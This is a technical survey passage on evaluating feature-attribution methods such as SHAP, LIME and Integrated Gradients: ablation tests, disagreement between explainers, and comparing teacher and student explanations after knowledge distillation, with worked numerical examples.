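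The sensor example shows a milder form of this. Without $x_2$, the original network has an error of 1, but a retrained one can learn to output $x_1/2$ and reduce the error to 0.5. A retrained network can also learn from the blanking itself. If the explainer picks out the strokes of a handwritten 7 and the analyst blanks them, the blank area still has the shape of a 7. The new network may recognize the digit from that shape, and a good explanation would then score badly.

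### Randomising the weights

In a weight-randomisation test, the analyst explains a trained network, replaces its weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and explains it again with the same inputs and settings. The test checks only whether the explanation depends on what the network learned. If an image explainer produces much the same map both times, it may be tracing the edges in the picture. Haufe and colleagues say researchers often observe this resemblance between explanation maps and edges.

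Passing the test proves little, because an explainer that returned random numbers would also pass, since its output would change every time. Deep SHAP's attributions change with the weights too, but they are wrong for the one-unit network. For a sampling method, a change counts as a response to the weights only if it exceeds the noise floor.

SHAP maps from a trained network and a random one can look similar even when SHAP is working correctly. With a black reference image, black pixels always get a value of zero, so two maps of the same white digit on a black background will share a large blank area and the outline of the digit. The comparison should therefore include only the pixels that differ from the reference.

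### Attribution maps and ablation in heart scans

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) compares attribution maps with a direct test of the networks they explain. The networks use ultrasound videos to estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Researchers usually judge maps for such networks by how much of the highlighted area lies inside an expert's outline of the ventricle. Han and Kim tested a convolutional network with Grad-CAM and a transformer with a method that combines attention and gradients. They did not test SHAP, but their procedure would work for any attribution map.

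The overlap was 4.20 times the chance level for the convolutional network, 18% higher than the transformer's 3.55. Han and Kim measured chance by scoring random maps in the same way, because the usual estimate from the ventricle's area assumes that an uninformative map is evenly spread.

They then replaced the ventricle with pixels drawn from elsewhere in the scan, which removes its structure without leaving a black hole. To account for the disturbance that any replacement causes, they did the same to a control region of equal area. The ventricle's effect is

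$$u = |\mathrm{EF}_{\text{ventricle}} - \mathrm{EF}_0| - |\mathrm{EF}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{EF}_0|$$

where $\mathrm{EF}_0$ is the original prediction and the other two are the predictions after each replacement. For the convolutional network, replacing the ventricle moved the prediction 6.0 times as much as replacing the control region. For the transformer the ratio was only 2.0. In 62% of the transformer's cases, neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area had a noticeable effect, compared with 13% for the convolutional network.

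Because the replacement pixels are random, a second ablation gives a somewhat different $u$. Han and Kim therefore ran two independent batches, $A$ and $B$, of three ablations per case and calculated the reliability

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}\bigl((A+B)/2\bigr)}$$

The batches share only the real differences between cases, so their covariance estimates the variance of those differences. If that variance is 9 and each batch adds noise with a variance of 2, the average of the two batches has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, and its reliability is 9/10 = 0.9. The measured reliabilities were between 0.90 and 0.98, so noise explains little of the result.

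Han and Kim used the ablation as the standard to test whether a high overlap identifies the cases in which the network depends on the ventricle. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, overlap scored 0.52 for the transformer and 0.67 for the convolutional network. A map can therefore highlight the correct organ even when the network's prediction hardly depends on it.

A reliable ablation can still fail to test what it was meant to test. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only the two frames the expert had outlined, the effect on the transformer was no larger than that of the control region. Replacing it in all 32 frames doubled the effect relative to the control. The network could evidently recover the missing information from the other 30 frames, so someone who tested only two would have concluded that it ignores the ventricle.

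The direction of a change can affect SHAP's accuracy as much as its extent does. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested on 100 pairs of edited texts whether attributions could identify the internal features of a language model that an edit had affected. On the same scale, from guessing to perfect, SHAP scored 0.52 for removals and 0.79 for insertions.

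Another weakness of Han and Kim's comparison is that the overlap scores came from a different explainer for each network, so the 18% difference combines the effects of the networks and the explainers. The ablation used the same procedure for both networks, so the threefold difference in dependence is more trustworthy. However, the ablation tested only dependence on the structure inside the ventricle, so a network that relied on the ventricle's position could appear not to use the ventricle.

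### Which tests support a claim about one network

An analyst can check whether a program computes a particular network's SHAP values correctly by dividing the input into about 15 groups, calculating the exact values from all the coalitions with the chosen background, and comparing the program's estimates with them. This is the only check here that compares estimates with exact SHAP values, but accuracy with 15 groups does not guarantee accuracy with thousands of pixels.

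To claim that the network depends on a feature or region, the analyst has to run an ablation on that same network, with a realistic replacement, a control and a measure of reliability. An ablation measures the effect of removing the region from the complete input, while SHAP averages its effect over all coalitions, so the two numbers need not match. Deletion curves can support the weaker claim that SHAP orders the features better than chance for a given replacement, but only if the analyst also runs random orders. Han and Kim object that using these curves assumes the ranking being tested, but a meaningless ranking would do no better than a random one.

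Hand-built networks and planted data test the explainer and its software. If the explainer fails, there is good reason to look for a bug or a poor setting, but an explainer that passes may still fail on another network. Retraining shows how well a new network performs without certain features, and weight randomisation can only rule out an explainer. None of these tests removes the limit set by the impossibility theorem.

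## Interpreting disagreement between explainers

SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients often give three different attributions for the same neural network prediction. The network and input are the same, so the differences come from the explainers and their settings. The differences can still carry information about the network, because explainers disagree more on some networks than on others.

### Six measures of agreement

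The best-known study of the problem is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues released in February 2022. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work in American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one explainer to a prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often found that explainers disagreed. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different explainers were not comparable, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

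Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two explainers give the following attributions for the refusal of a loan:

| | Income | Debt | Age | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Explainer B | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

A's order by absolute size is income, debt, age, rent, and B's is debt, income, age, rent. Four of the measures use only the top $k$ features, here with $k = 3$. The other two use every feature, or a set the user picks.

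| Measure | Definition | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ in the same position in both | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.8 |
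| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both rank in the same order | 5/6 |

Spearman's correlation is $1 - 6\sum d_i^2/(n^3-n)$, where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. With four features, and income and debt each moving one place, the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The same pair of explanations thus scores anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the measure, so saying that two explainers agree means little without naming the measure. The measures also have different chance levels. With seven features and $k = 5$, two top-five lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. Rank agreement, by contrast, drops to zero if one explainer puts a new feature at the top and leaves the rest in order, because every other feature moves down a place.

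### Results for neural networks

Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used two tables (COMPAS and German Credit), a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. They raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much. On COMPAS, they ran Kernel SHAP on all 128 coalitions of its seven features, so coalition sampling cannot account for any of the disagreement there.

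For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on several inputs, meaning that the two explainers ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients consistently disagreed. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, and it was stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS.

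The news classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network for text. For most pairs of explainers, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1. This is low, but random rankings would have scored about 0.02, because the articles averaged about 44 words.

On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 for ResNet-18, an image network, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. This gap does not show that LIME and Kernel SHAP are more dependable, because they ranked a limited number of predefined regions, while the gradient methods ranked individual pixels, most of which have almost no effect on the network's output.

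### How people choose between explanations

The researchers then showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people from universities and companies (the paper's introduction gives 24). For each pair of explainers, the researchers picked the defendant on whom the two rankings correlated best. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

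When participants who saw a disagreement said which explanation they would rely on, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, about a third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Intuition is a poor basis for this choice because it leads participants to favour the explanation they expected.

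The study is often cited for its finding that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary heuristics or no way of resolving disagreements. That figure comes from the 14 participants who had met disagreement in their own work and described how they handled it. Seven had a personal rule, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way of resolving it, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The sample is far too small to estimate how common these habits are, but it shows that experienced users had no shared procedure.

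These results are for the tools and networks of early 2022. The journal version of *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, published in 2024, covers six models instead of eight and uses milder wording about "ad hoc heuristics".

Later work has also found disagreement between explainers. On a California housing dataset, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, measured pairwise rank agreement of 56% between SmoothGrad and LIME for an ordinary neural network, where random rankings would give 50%. The gradient and Integrated Gradients reached 87%, although they had disagreed on COMPAS, so a pair's agreement on one dataset does not predict its agreement on another. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, reports that two versions of SHAP and LIME still sometimes assign opposite signs to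 the same range of a feature's values.

### Six correct answers for one unit

Explainers can disagree even when each works correctly. One example is the earlier one-unit network $f(x_1,x_2) = \max(0,\,2x_1+x_2-2)$ at the input (1, 1), where its output is 1, with (0, 0) as the reference.

| Explainer | Where it examines the network | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP | All four coalitions | (1/2, 1/2) |
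| Integrated Gradients | The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| LIME | All four coalitions, with more weight on those close to the input | (2/3, 2/3) |
| Removal of one feature at a time | The input and the two coalitions that lack one feature | (1, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | Random points around (1, 1) | (1.63, 0.81) |
| Gradient | The immediate surroundings of (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The gradient correctly predicts that raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.2, and removal correctly shows that setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients each divide the output of 1 between the features correctly under their own rule.

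LIME and SmoothGrad each have an extra setting. The LIME row uses a linear fit with an intercept, and each absent feature halves a coalition's weight. If all coalitions counted equally, LIME would return (1/2, 1/2), as SHAP does. If the weights fell off very steeply, it would approach (1, 1), the result of removal. The SmoothGrad row uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The unit stays active for about 81% of the noisy copies, so the average gradient is 0.81 × (2, 1).

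The six measures from the previous pages would work poorly in this case. All the signs are positive and both features are always in the top two, so feature agreement and sign agreement are perfect even though the attributions for $x_1$ range from 1/2 to 2. SHAP also gives the two features equal attributions, so its rank agreement with the gradient depends on how the program breaks ties.

### Explainers as local approximations

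Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general account of why this happens. They show that eight common explainers, including all six in the table, replace the network $f$ near an input $x_0$ with a linear model $g$. Each explainer returns the coefficients of

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\bigr]$$

where $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input and $\ell$ is a loss that measures how far $g$ is from $f$ at the disturbed point. The distribution of $\xi$ defines the neighbourhood. For SHAP and LIME, $\xi$ switches features on and off, and the loss compares outputs. For Integrated Gradients it shrinks the whole input towards zero, and for SmoothGrad it adds Gaussian noise, and in both cases the loss compares slopes. DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM do not fit the scheme.

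An approximation can be accurate near one input and inaccurate near another. The unit's gradient gives the plane $2x_1 + x_2 - 2$, which matches the network exactly around (1, 1) but equals −2 at (0, 0), where the network outputs 0. SHAP's additive model is exact at both points, but when only one feature is present, it gives 1/2 while the network outputs 0.

Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any linear model can achieve when approximating the network. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in another. For a linear network $d$ is zero, so the bound is trivial. For other networks, no explanation is best everywhere, so the analyst has to say which changes to the input matter.

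#### Slopes and contributions

Explainers can disagree even on a linear network. Suppose $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (1, 4), with a reference of zero. The gradient is (2, 1). SHAP, Integrated Gradients, removal and gradient × input all return (2, 4), which is each slope times the feature's distance from the reference. The gradient ranks $x_1$ higher and the other methods rank $x_2$ higher, but both rankings describe the same function.

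This accounts for much of the pattern that Krishna and colleagues found. When Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a life-expectancy network, the gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar results, and LIME, Kernel SHAP, removal, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input formed a separate cluster. Comparing methods across the two clusters means comparing slopes with contributions. An analyst can remove that part of the disagreement by multiplying the gradient by the distance from the reference.

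Han and colleagues propose choosing between explainers by "model recovery", which requires the explanation of a linear network to return the network's coefficients. On continuous data, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass, while SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients fail because they return coefficients times inputs. The rule suits an analyst who wants slopes, but it is a weak reason to reject SHAP, which is designed to divide up an output. Han and colleagues also note that a small change to the loss removes the failure in the linear case.

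Another, more serious example against switching features on and off is a network that computes $\sin(\pi x)$. Its output is 0 at both the input, $x = 1$, and the reference, $x = 0$. SHAP and removal therefore both return zero, although the slope at the input is about −3.1.

#### Interactions, correlations and settings

*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between explainers to differences in how they divide up interactions and how they treat correlated features. It reduces both sources of disagreement by splitting the input space into regions where they have little influence. In the unit, for example, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and removal all return (0.2, 0.1) if the reference is (0.9, 0.9), because the unit stays active throughout and behaves like a linear function. However, these attributions explain only why the output is 1 instead of 0.7, not why it is above zero.

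One explainer can also give different attributions when its settings change. With (1, 0) as the reference, SHAP assigns the unit's features (0, 1), and with (0, 1) it assigns (1, 0). These attributions differ more than those of SHAP and Integrated Gradients did with a common reference. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies such settings in networks that detect floods in radar images, and counts them as a source of disagreement alongside the choice of explainer. An apparent disagreement between SHAP and LIME may therefore come from their default settings.

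### Unreliability, different questions or the wrong unit of analysis

Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as a warning. They suggest that the true explanation is harder to generate for more complex models, so different explainers may produce "differently false" ones. *XALIGN* concludes that agreement across explainers indicates robustness, and that an analyst should look harder at regions where they disagree before acting on a prediction.

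Disagreement between explainers is informative even without assuming that there is a single true explanation. If a network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then SHAP, Integrated Gradients and feature removal must agree when they share a reference, because each returns the change in the feature's own function. If they disagree, the features must interact somewhere between the reference and the input. The disagreement therefore reflects a property of the network and shows that a single list of numbers leaves out something important.

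Explainers that disagree can all be correct, as all six attributions for the unit were. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, since each depends on the choice of value function, reference, path from the reference to the input, distribution of perturbed inputs, and rule for passing credit back through the layers. But explainers do agree on additive networks, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they conclude from the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable. The theorem limits what one can infer from an attribution.

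Two programs that estimate SHAP values with the same value function and background data should agree, so a clear difference between them points to too small a sample or a bug.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) examines claims that one network has more stable explanations than another, which researchers sometimes base on a single explainer. Elangovan and Ting trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heat maps before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM, and did not test SHAP. Their main measure was the overlap between the highlighted areas, but they also reported the correlation between whole maps. Higher numbers mean more stability.

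| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that researchers should either confirm a claim about stability with several explainers or restrict it to the one they used. They accept that explainers measure different things, and see this as a further reason not to generalise from one.

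Their case for restricting the claim is convincing, and the table supports a stronger version of it. ResNet50V2, which they describe as a failure under both explainers, ranks first under both when stability is measured by correlation instead of overlap. Stability therefore depends on the combination of network, explainer and measure. This weakens their advice to prefer DenseNet201 in medical products, because that advice rests on the overlap figures. DenseNet201's similar scores of 0.699 and 0.690 show that its LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ maps changed by similar amounts during fine-tuning, not that the two explainers highlight the same parts of an X-ray.

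### Why agreement is weak evidence

Neither disagreement nor agreement between explainers proves whether they are correct. Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients, for example, agree on the unit only because they share a straight-line approximation, and neither gives the exact SHAP values. Explainers that share an assumption will often agree even when it is false, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between explainers that don't share one.

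On a network with one input, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and removal always return the same number if they share a reference, so their agreement provides no more evidence than one of them alone. Even an exact SHAP value does not show whether the output rises or falls as the input increases.

Schwarzschild and colleagues show that developers can also produce agreement deliberately. They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets both to predict the right class and to make the gradient and Integrated Gradients agree. They measured agreement by a mixture of two correlations, one between the attributions and one between their ranks. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much agreement counts in training.

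With $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the housing data rose from 87% to 96% on new inputs. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was used in training. Agreement between LIME and SHAP also increased. The networks lost some accuracy (less than two percentage points in one comparison on electricity price data) but remained more accurate than a linear model.

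Agreement probably spread to other explainers because the networks became more nearly linear. The gradient is the slope at the input, and Integrated Gradients uses the average slope along the path from a baseline to the input. The easiest way to make the two match is to keep the slope the same everywhere, which makes the function linear and leaves little room for explainers to differ. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose this pair with that effect in mind.

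Schwarzschild and colleagues change the network and leave the explainers as they were. A developer who can choose the network may find this worthwhile, since it then matters less which explainer a colleague uses. It does not help someone who has to explain an existing teacher, because the retrained network is a different model and its explanations do not apply to the original. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that better consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable, but they suggest that it may justify more trust in the explanations. That is reasonable if the network has become close to linear. The agreement score alone does not establish this, but an analyst can check it directly by measuring how well a linear model reproduces the network's outputs.

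### An order for diagnosing a disagreement

When two explainers disagree about a prediction, the analyst should first check the causes that are easiest to rule out. The first four steps below mostly involve reading the settings, while the last two require running the network again.

1. Check that both explainers explain the same output score. One program may use the probability of a class and another the logit. With two classes, attributions for the probability of "refused" are exactly the negatives of those for "approved", so a complete reversal of signs usually means that the programs explain different classes. With three or more classes, *XALIGN* draws a separate picture for each one.

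2. Check that they use the same features. If one explainer scores pixels and the other regions, or one scores tokens and the other words, rerun SHAP on the common regions or words.

3. Give both the same reference, and put them in the same units. Multiply a gradient by the distance between the input and the reference. For the linear network at (1, 4), this turns (2, 1) into (2, 4), and the disagreement disappears.

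4. Check the value function and whatever plays its part in the other explainer. Two SHAP programs may differ because one is marginal and the other conditional. LIME has a rule for weighting coalitions, and Integrated Gradients has a path. If SHAP and Integrated Gradients still differ after step 3, as they do for the unit, they divide an interaction differently, and no setting will reconcile them.

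5. Compare the gap with the noise floor of each explainer. Suppose SHAP estimates for $x_1$ vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, and Integrated Gradients has no random element. The mean of five SHAP runs then has a standard error of about 0.013. The gap between 1/2 and 2/3 is more than twelve times as large, so it is not noise. A gap of 0.02 could easily be.

6. Test the claim that the decision depends on by running the network. To find out what happens if $x_1$ rises by a tenth, compute the output at (1.1, 1), which is 1.2. To find out whether the prediction survives without $x_2$, compute it at (1, 0), which gives 0. The gradient predicts the first result and removal the second.

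A general faithfulness benchmark is a poor substitute for step 6, because its ranking of explainers can depend on how it changes the features. In tests by Han and colleagues on the life-expectancy network, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients were better at identifying unimportant features when the test replaced features with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad were better when it added random noise. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares faithfulness metrics used on tabular data and finds that they also disagree, so an analyst who picks an explainer by its score still has to choose which metric to use.

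Some disagreements remain after all six steps because running the network cannot resolve them. Whether $x_1$ gets half or two thirds of the unit's output depends on the rule for sharing credit for a joint effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients use different rules, so the analyst has to choose one and name it.

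## Comparing a teacher's explanation with its student's

People who distil a network usually want the student to match the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (2025) gives the example of a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. A compressed version should highlight the same suspicious regions as the full one, so that clinicians can check its predictions. Alharbi and colleagues compared the SHAP maps of a teacher and its student, found that they differed, and concluded that ordinary distillation may not pass on the teacher's explanations. But SHAP values can also differ between two networks because of confidence differences, sampling noise or randomness in training.

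### How XDistillation works

Alharbi and colleagues designed a method called XDistillation to bring the two explanations closer together. In their main experiment, on CIFAR-10, the teacher was VGG16, a network with 14.7 million parameters, and the student was the smaller VGG7. The method has four steps:

1. Run SHAP on the teacher to get the "ground truth" maps.
2. Divide each picture into 19 superpixels and add up the SHAP values inside each one. In the raw maps most values are zero and the rest are scattered over three colour channels, and a network could not learn to reproduce them.
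3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and expands it again, to produce the summed SHAP map from the picture alone.
4. Freeze the autoencoder and attach it to the student, whose final layers then receive both the student's own features and the autoencoder's output. Train this combined network on the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities.

For each new picture, the finished student uses the autoencoder to estimate the teacher's map instead of running SHAP. The final layers can use or ignore that estimate. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues point out that the explanation and the prediction therefore come from separate models. Step 4 does not reward the student for having SHAP values similar to the teacher's, so the researchers had to measure the similarity afterwards.

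The maps are "ground truth" only in a weak sense. They are estimates of the teacher's SHAP values, and their sum over a superpixel equals the superpixel's own SHAP value only if the network has no interactions beyond pairs. It is also unclear which output the maps explain. Alharbi and colleagues mention raw values such as −5 and +3, which cannot be SHAP values for a probability, because no feature can change a probability by more than 1. Yet they justify the autoencoder's design by noting that SHAP values for a probability lie between −1 and 1.

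### The CIFAR-10 results

Alharbi and colleagues compared explanations by calculating the mean squared error between the student's map and the teacher's. They also scored how much the most important superpixels in the two maps overlapped with the same sign, using pictures that both networks classified correctly.

| Measure | Ordinary distillation | XDistillation |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 90.2% | 90.9% |
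| Parameters | 2,781,386 | 3,521,276 |
| Error, SHAP | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Error, Grad-CAM | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Error, LIME | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Sign overlap, SHAP | 68.3% | 70.5% |
| Sign overlap, Grad-CAM | 56.1% | 62.0% |
| Sign overlap, LIME | 50.1% | 54.4% |

The errors hardly differ. For SHAP, the error is 0.027 with ordinary distillation and 0.026 with XDistillation. The square roots of these errors, 0.164 and 0.161, give the typical difference between a student's value and the teacher's. If an error of 0.027 means that ordinary distillation failed to pass on the teacher's explanations, then XDistillation failed too.

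The overlap scores are more favourable, with XDistillation ahead by 2.2 to 5.9 points. With around 9,000 pictures, the choice of pictures should add an error of at most about half a point to each score, so the differences between these particular networks are probably real. Comparing the two methods, however, would require several students trained by each, and Alharbi and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. If retraining a student typically moved its SHAP overlap by 2 points, the difference between two single students would typically vary by 2.8 points, more than the smallest lead of 2.2 points.

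The XDistillation student also has 27% more parameters. The autoencoder accounts for about 199,000 of the 740,000 extra parameters, and the rest presumably come from the larger final layers. With VGG11 as the student, XDistillation added only 4% more parameters, and its accuracy lead over ordinary distillation fell from 0.7 points to 0.18. The lead may have shrunk because less capacity was added or because VGG11 was already closer to the teacher's accuracy. A fairer control would attach an equally large autoencoder trained on a task unrelated to SHAP, such as reproducing the picture.

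Neither comparison includes scores for a student trained without a teacher, so the results cannot show whether ordinary distillation transferred none of the teacher's explanation, some of it, or nearly as much as any method could.

Alharbi and colleagues also showed 30 people heat maps of the teacher, the XDistillation student and an ordinary student, and asked which two networks were most alike. They made these maps by occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records the class score. Eighteen people chose the teacher and the XDistillation student, and five chose the two students. If everyone had guessed, 18 or more would have picked the first pair only about once in 400 tests. This is the best evidence in the study, because occlusion measures how the networks respond to a change and does not depend on SHAP. However, the test used only one student of each kind and relied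 on people's impressions of how similar the maps looked. Correlating the occlusion scores would have been more precise.

### Two networks with identical outputs

Even a large and repeatable gap between SHAP maps can be interpreted in more than one way. In the earlier example, the teacher outputs $a$ and the student outputs $b$, two binary features that are always equal in the data. The networks give the same answer for every real case, so the student has nothing left to learn from the teacher's outputs. The table shows the value function for the input (1, 1) when each feature equals 1 in half the cases.

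| Coalition | Marginal, teacher | Marginal, student | Conditional, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The marginal SHAP values are therefore (0.5, 0) for the teacher and (0, 0.5) for the student, while the conditional values are (0.25, 0.25) for both.

The marginal values correctly show that the networks respond to different inputs. If the sensor that supplies $b$ breaks and reads 0, the teacher still outputs 1 but the student outputs 0. The marginal values do not show that the student learned badly, since it could not have learned from the data which feature the teacher used. The agreement under conditional SHAP is even less informative, because every network with these outputs on the data gets the same conditional values.

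A student that outputs $wa + (1-w)b$ matches the teacher on all the distillation data for any weight $w$. Its marginal SHAP values are $(0.5w,\ 0.5(1-w))$, so a student can match the teacher perfectly on that data with any division of the credit between $a$ and $b$.

### Differences that come from confidence

Suppose that a teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and its student gives it 0.80, while both average 0.10 for that class over the background data. The teacher's SHAP values must add up to 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 and the student's to 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so the two attributions cannot be equal, regardless of how the networks compute their predictions.

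To see how this affects a comparison, let both networks divide the credit among three superpixels in the proportions 50:30:20.

| | Superpixel 1 | Superpixel 2 | Superpixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.445 | 0.267 | 0.178 | 0.89 |
| Student | 0.350 | 0.210 | 0.140 | 0.70 |

The mean squared error is about 0.005, although the signs, ranks and proportions are identical. Something similar may have happened in the XDistillation study. A rival method that matches the activity of individual neurons had a Grad-CAM error of 0.246, about ten times that of ordinary distillation, but its sign overlap was higher (58.6% against 56.1%). A difference in the overall scale of the maps would explain both results.

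Dividing each attribution by its row's total makes the two rows equal, but this is unreliable when positive and negative values nearly cancel, leaving a total close to zero. Cosine similarity is safer, and it measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, ignoring their overall size. The analyst should report the difference in confidence separately, since the networks really do differ in this respect.

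Some recent studies of compressed models use measures that depend on the model's confidence. *Explainable Multi-Loss Distillation Framework for Efficient and Interpretable Shrimp Disease Text Classification* (2026) compares students trained with different distillation losses by their average absolute SHAP value, and interprets the highest, 0.0212, as stronger feature attribution. In the example above, the teacher's average is 0.30 and the student's is 0.23, even though they rely on the superpixels in the same proportions. A higher average SHAP value may therefore mean only that a student's outputs are further from their mean.

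*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examines language models after some of their attention layers are pruned. Pruning often reduced one of its measures, comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's confidence when the most important words are deleted. The paper acknowledges that pruned models start out less confident, which tends to lower the score. If deleting all three superpixels returned both networks in the example to 0.10, comprehensiveness would be 0.89 for the teacher and 0.70 for the student.

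Explaining logits instead of probabilities creates a different problem, because two networks with identical probabilities can get different SHAP values. Suppose the teacher's logits for "yes" and "no" are $a$ and 0, and the student's are $a + 5b$ and $5b$. Adding the same amount to both logits does not change the probabilities, so the two networks agree on every input. At (1, 1), however, marginal SHAP values for the "yes" logit are (0.5, 0) for the teacher and (0.5, 2.5) for the student. The distillation loss doesn't prevent this because it compares probabilities. Explaining the difference between the two logits gives (0.5, 0) for both networks. With more than two classes, the analyst can subtract the average logit from each logit.

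*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a possible case in practice. The study trained a deep network on gene data many times, changing only the random seed. The SHAP values of one pair of networks were almost exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −0.958. Those values explained a logit, and according to the paper, such a reversal does not prove that the networks' class preferences were reversed. LIME, which explained the probability, found only one pattern of explanation. The contrast may come from explaining a logit rather than a probability, but SHAP and LIME also differ in other ways.

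### Comparing outputs before explanations

Real students rarely match their teachers as well as the student in the $a$ and $b$ example. Stanton and colleagues distilled a group of five ResNet-56 networks into a single one on CIFAR-100 and tried many ways of altering the training images. The best student agreed with its teacher on 86% of test images. The networks predicted different classes for the other 14%, so we should not expect their explanations to match on those images.

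Longer training did not make the student fully match its teacher. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-20 into an identical network, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. It reached almost full agreement only when the teacher's weights made up at least 37.5% of the mixture used as its starting weights. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* also found that agreement was always below 100%, including with smaller training sets.

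A gap in SHAP values has to come from a gap in outputs somewhere. Let $d(S)$ be the teacher's value function minus the student's for coalition $S$. Shapley's formula is linear, so

$$\phi_i^{\text{teacher}} - \phi_i^{\text{student}} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[d(S \cup \{i\}) - d(S)\bigr]$$

If the two value functions never differ by more than $\epsilon$, each bracket lies between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$. The weights add up to 1, so the difference between the SHAP values also lies in that range. In the $a$ and $b$ example, the value functions differ by 0.5 when only one feature is present, and the SHAP values also differ by 0.5.

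Most coalitions represent masked inputs, such as a picture with some patches replaced. Ordinary distillation trains the student on real pictures, so a gap in SHAP values may show only that the two networks react differently to replaced patches. Adding masked pictures to the distillation data might reduce the gap. It could also reduce agreement on ordinary test images, as training on noise or unrelated images did in experiments by Stanton and colleagues.

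### How much networks differ after retraining

Retraining alone can change which features a network uses, so to judge the difference between a teacher's SHAP explanation and its student's, an analyst needs to know how much the explanations would differ between two separately trained copies of the same network.

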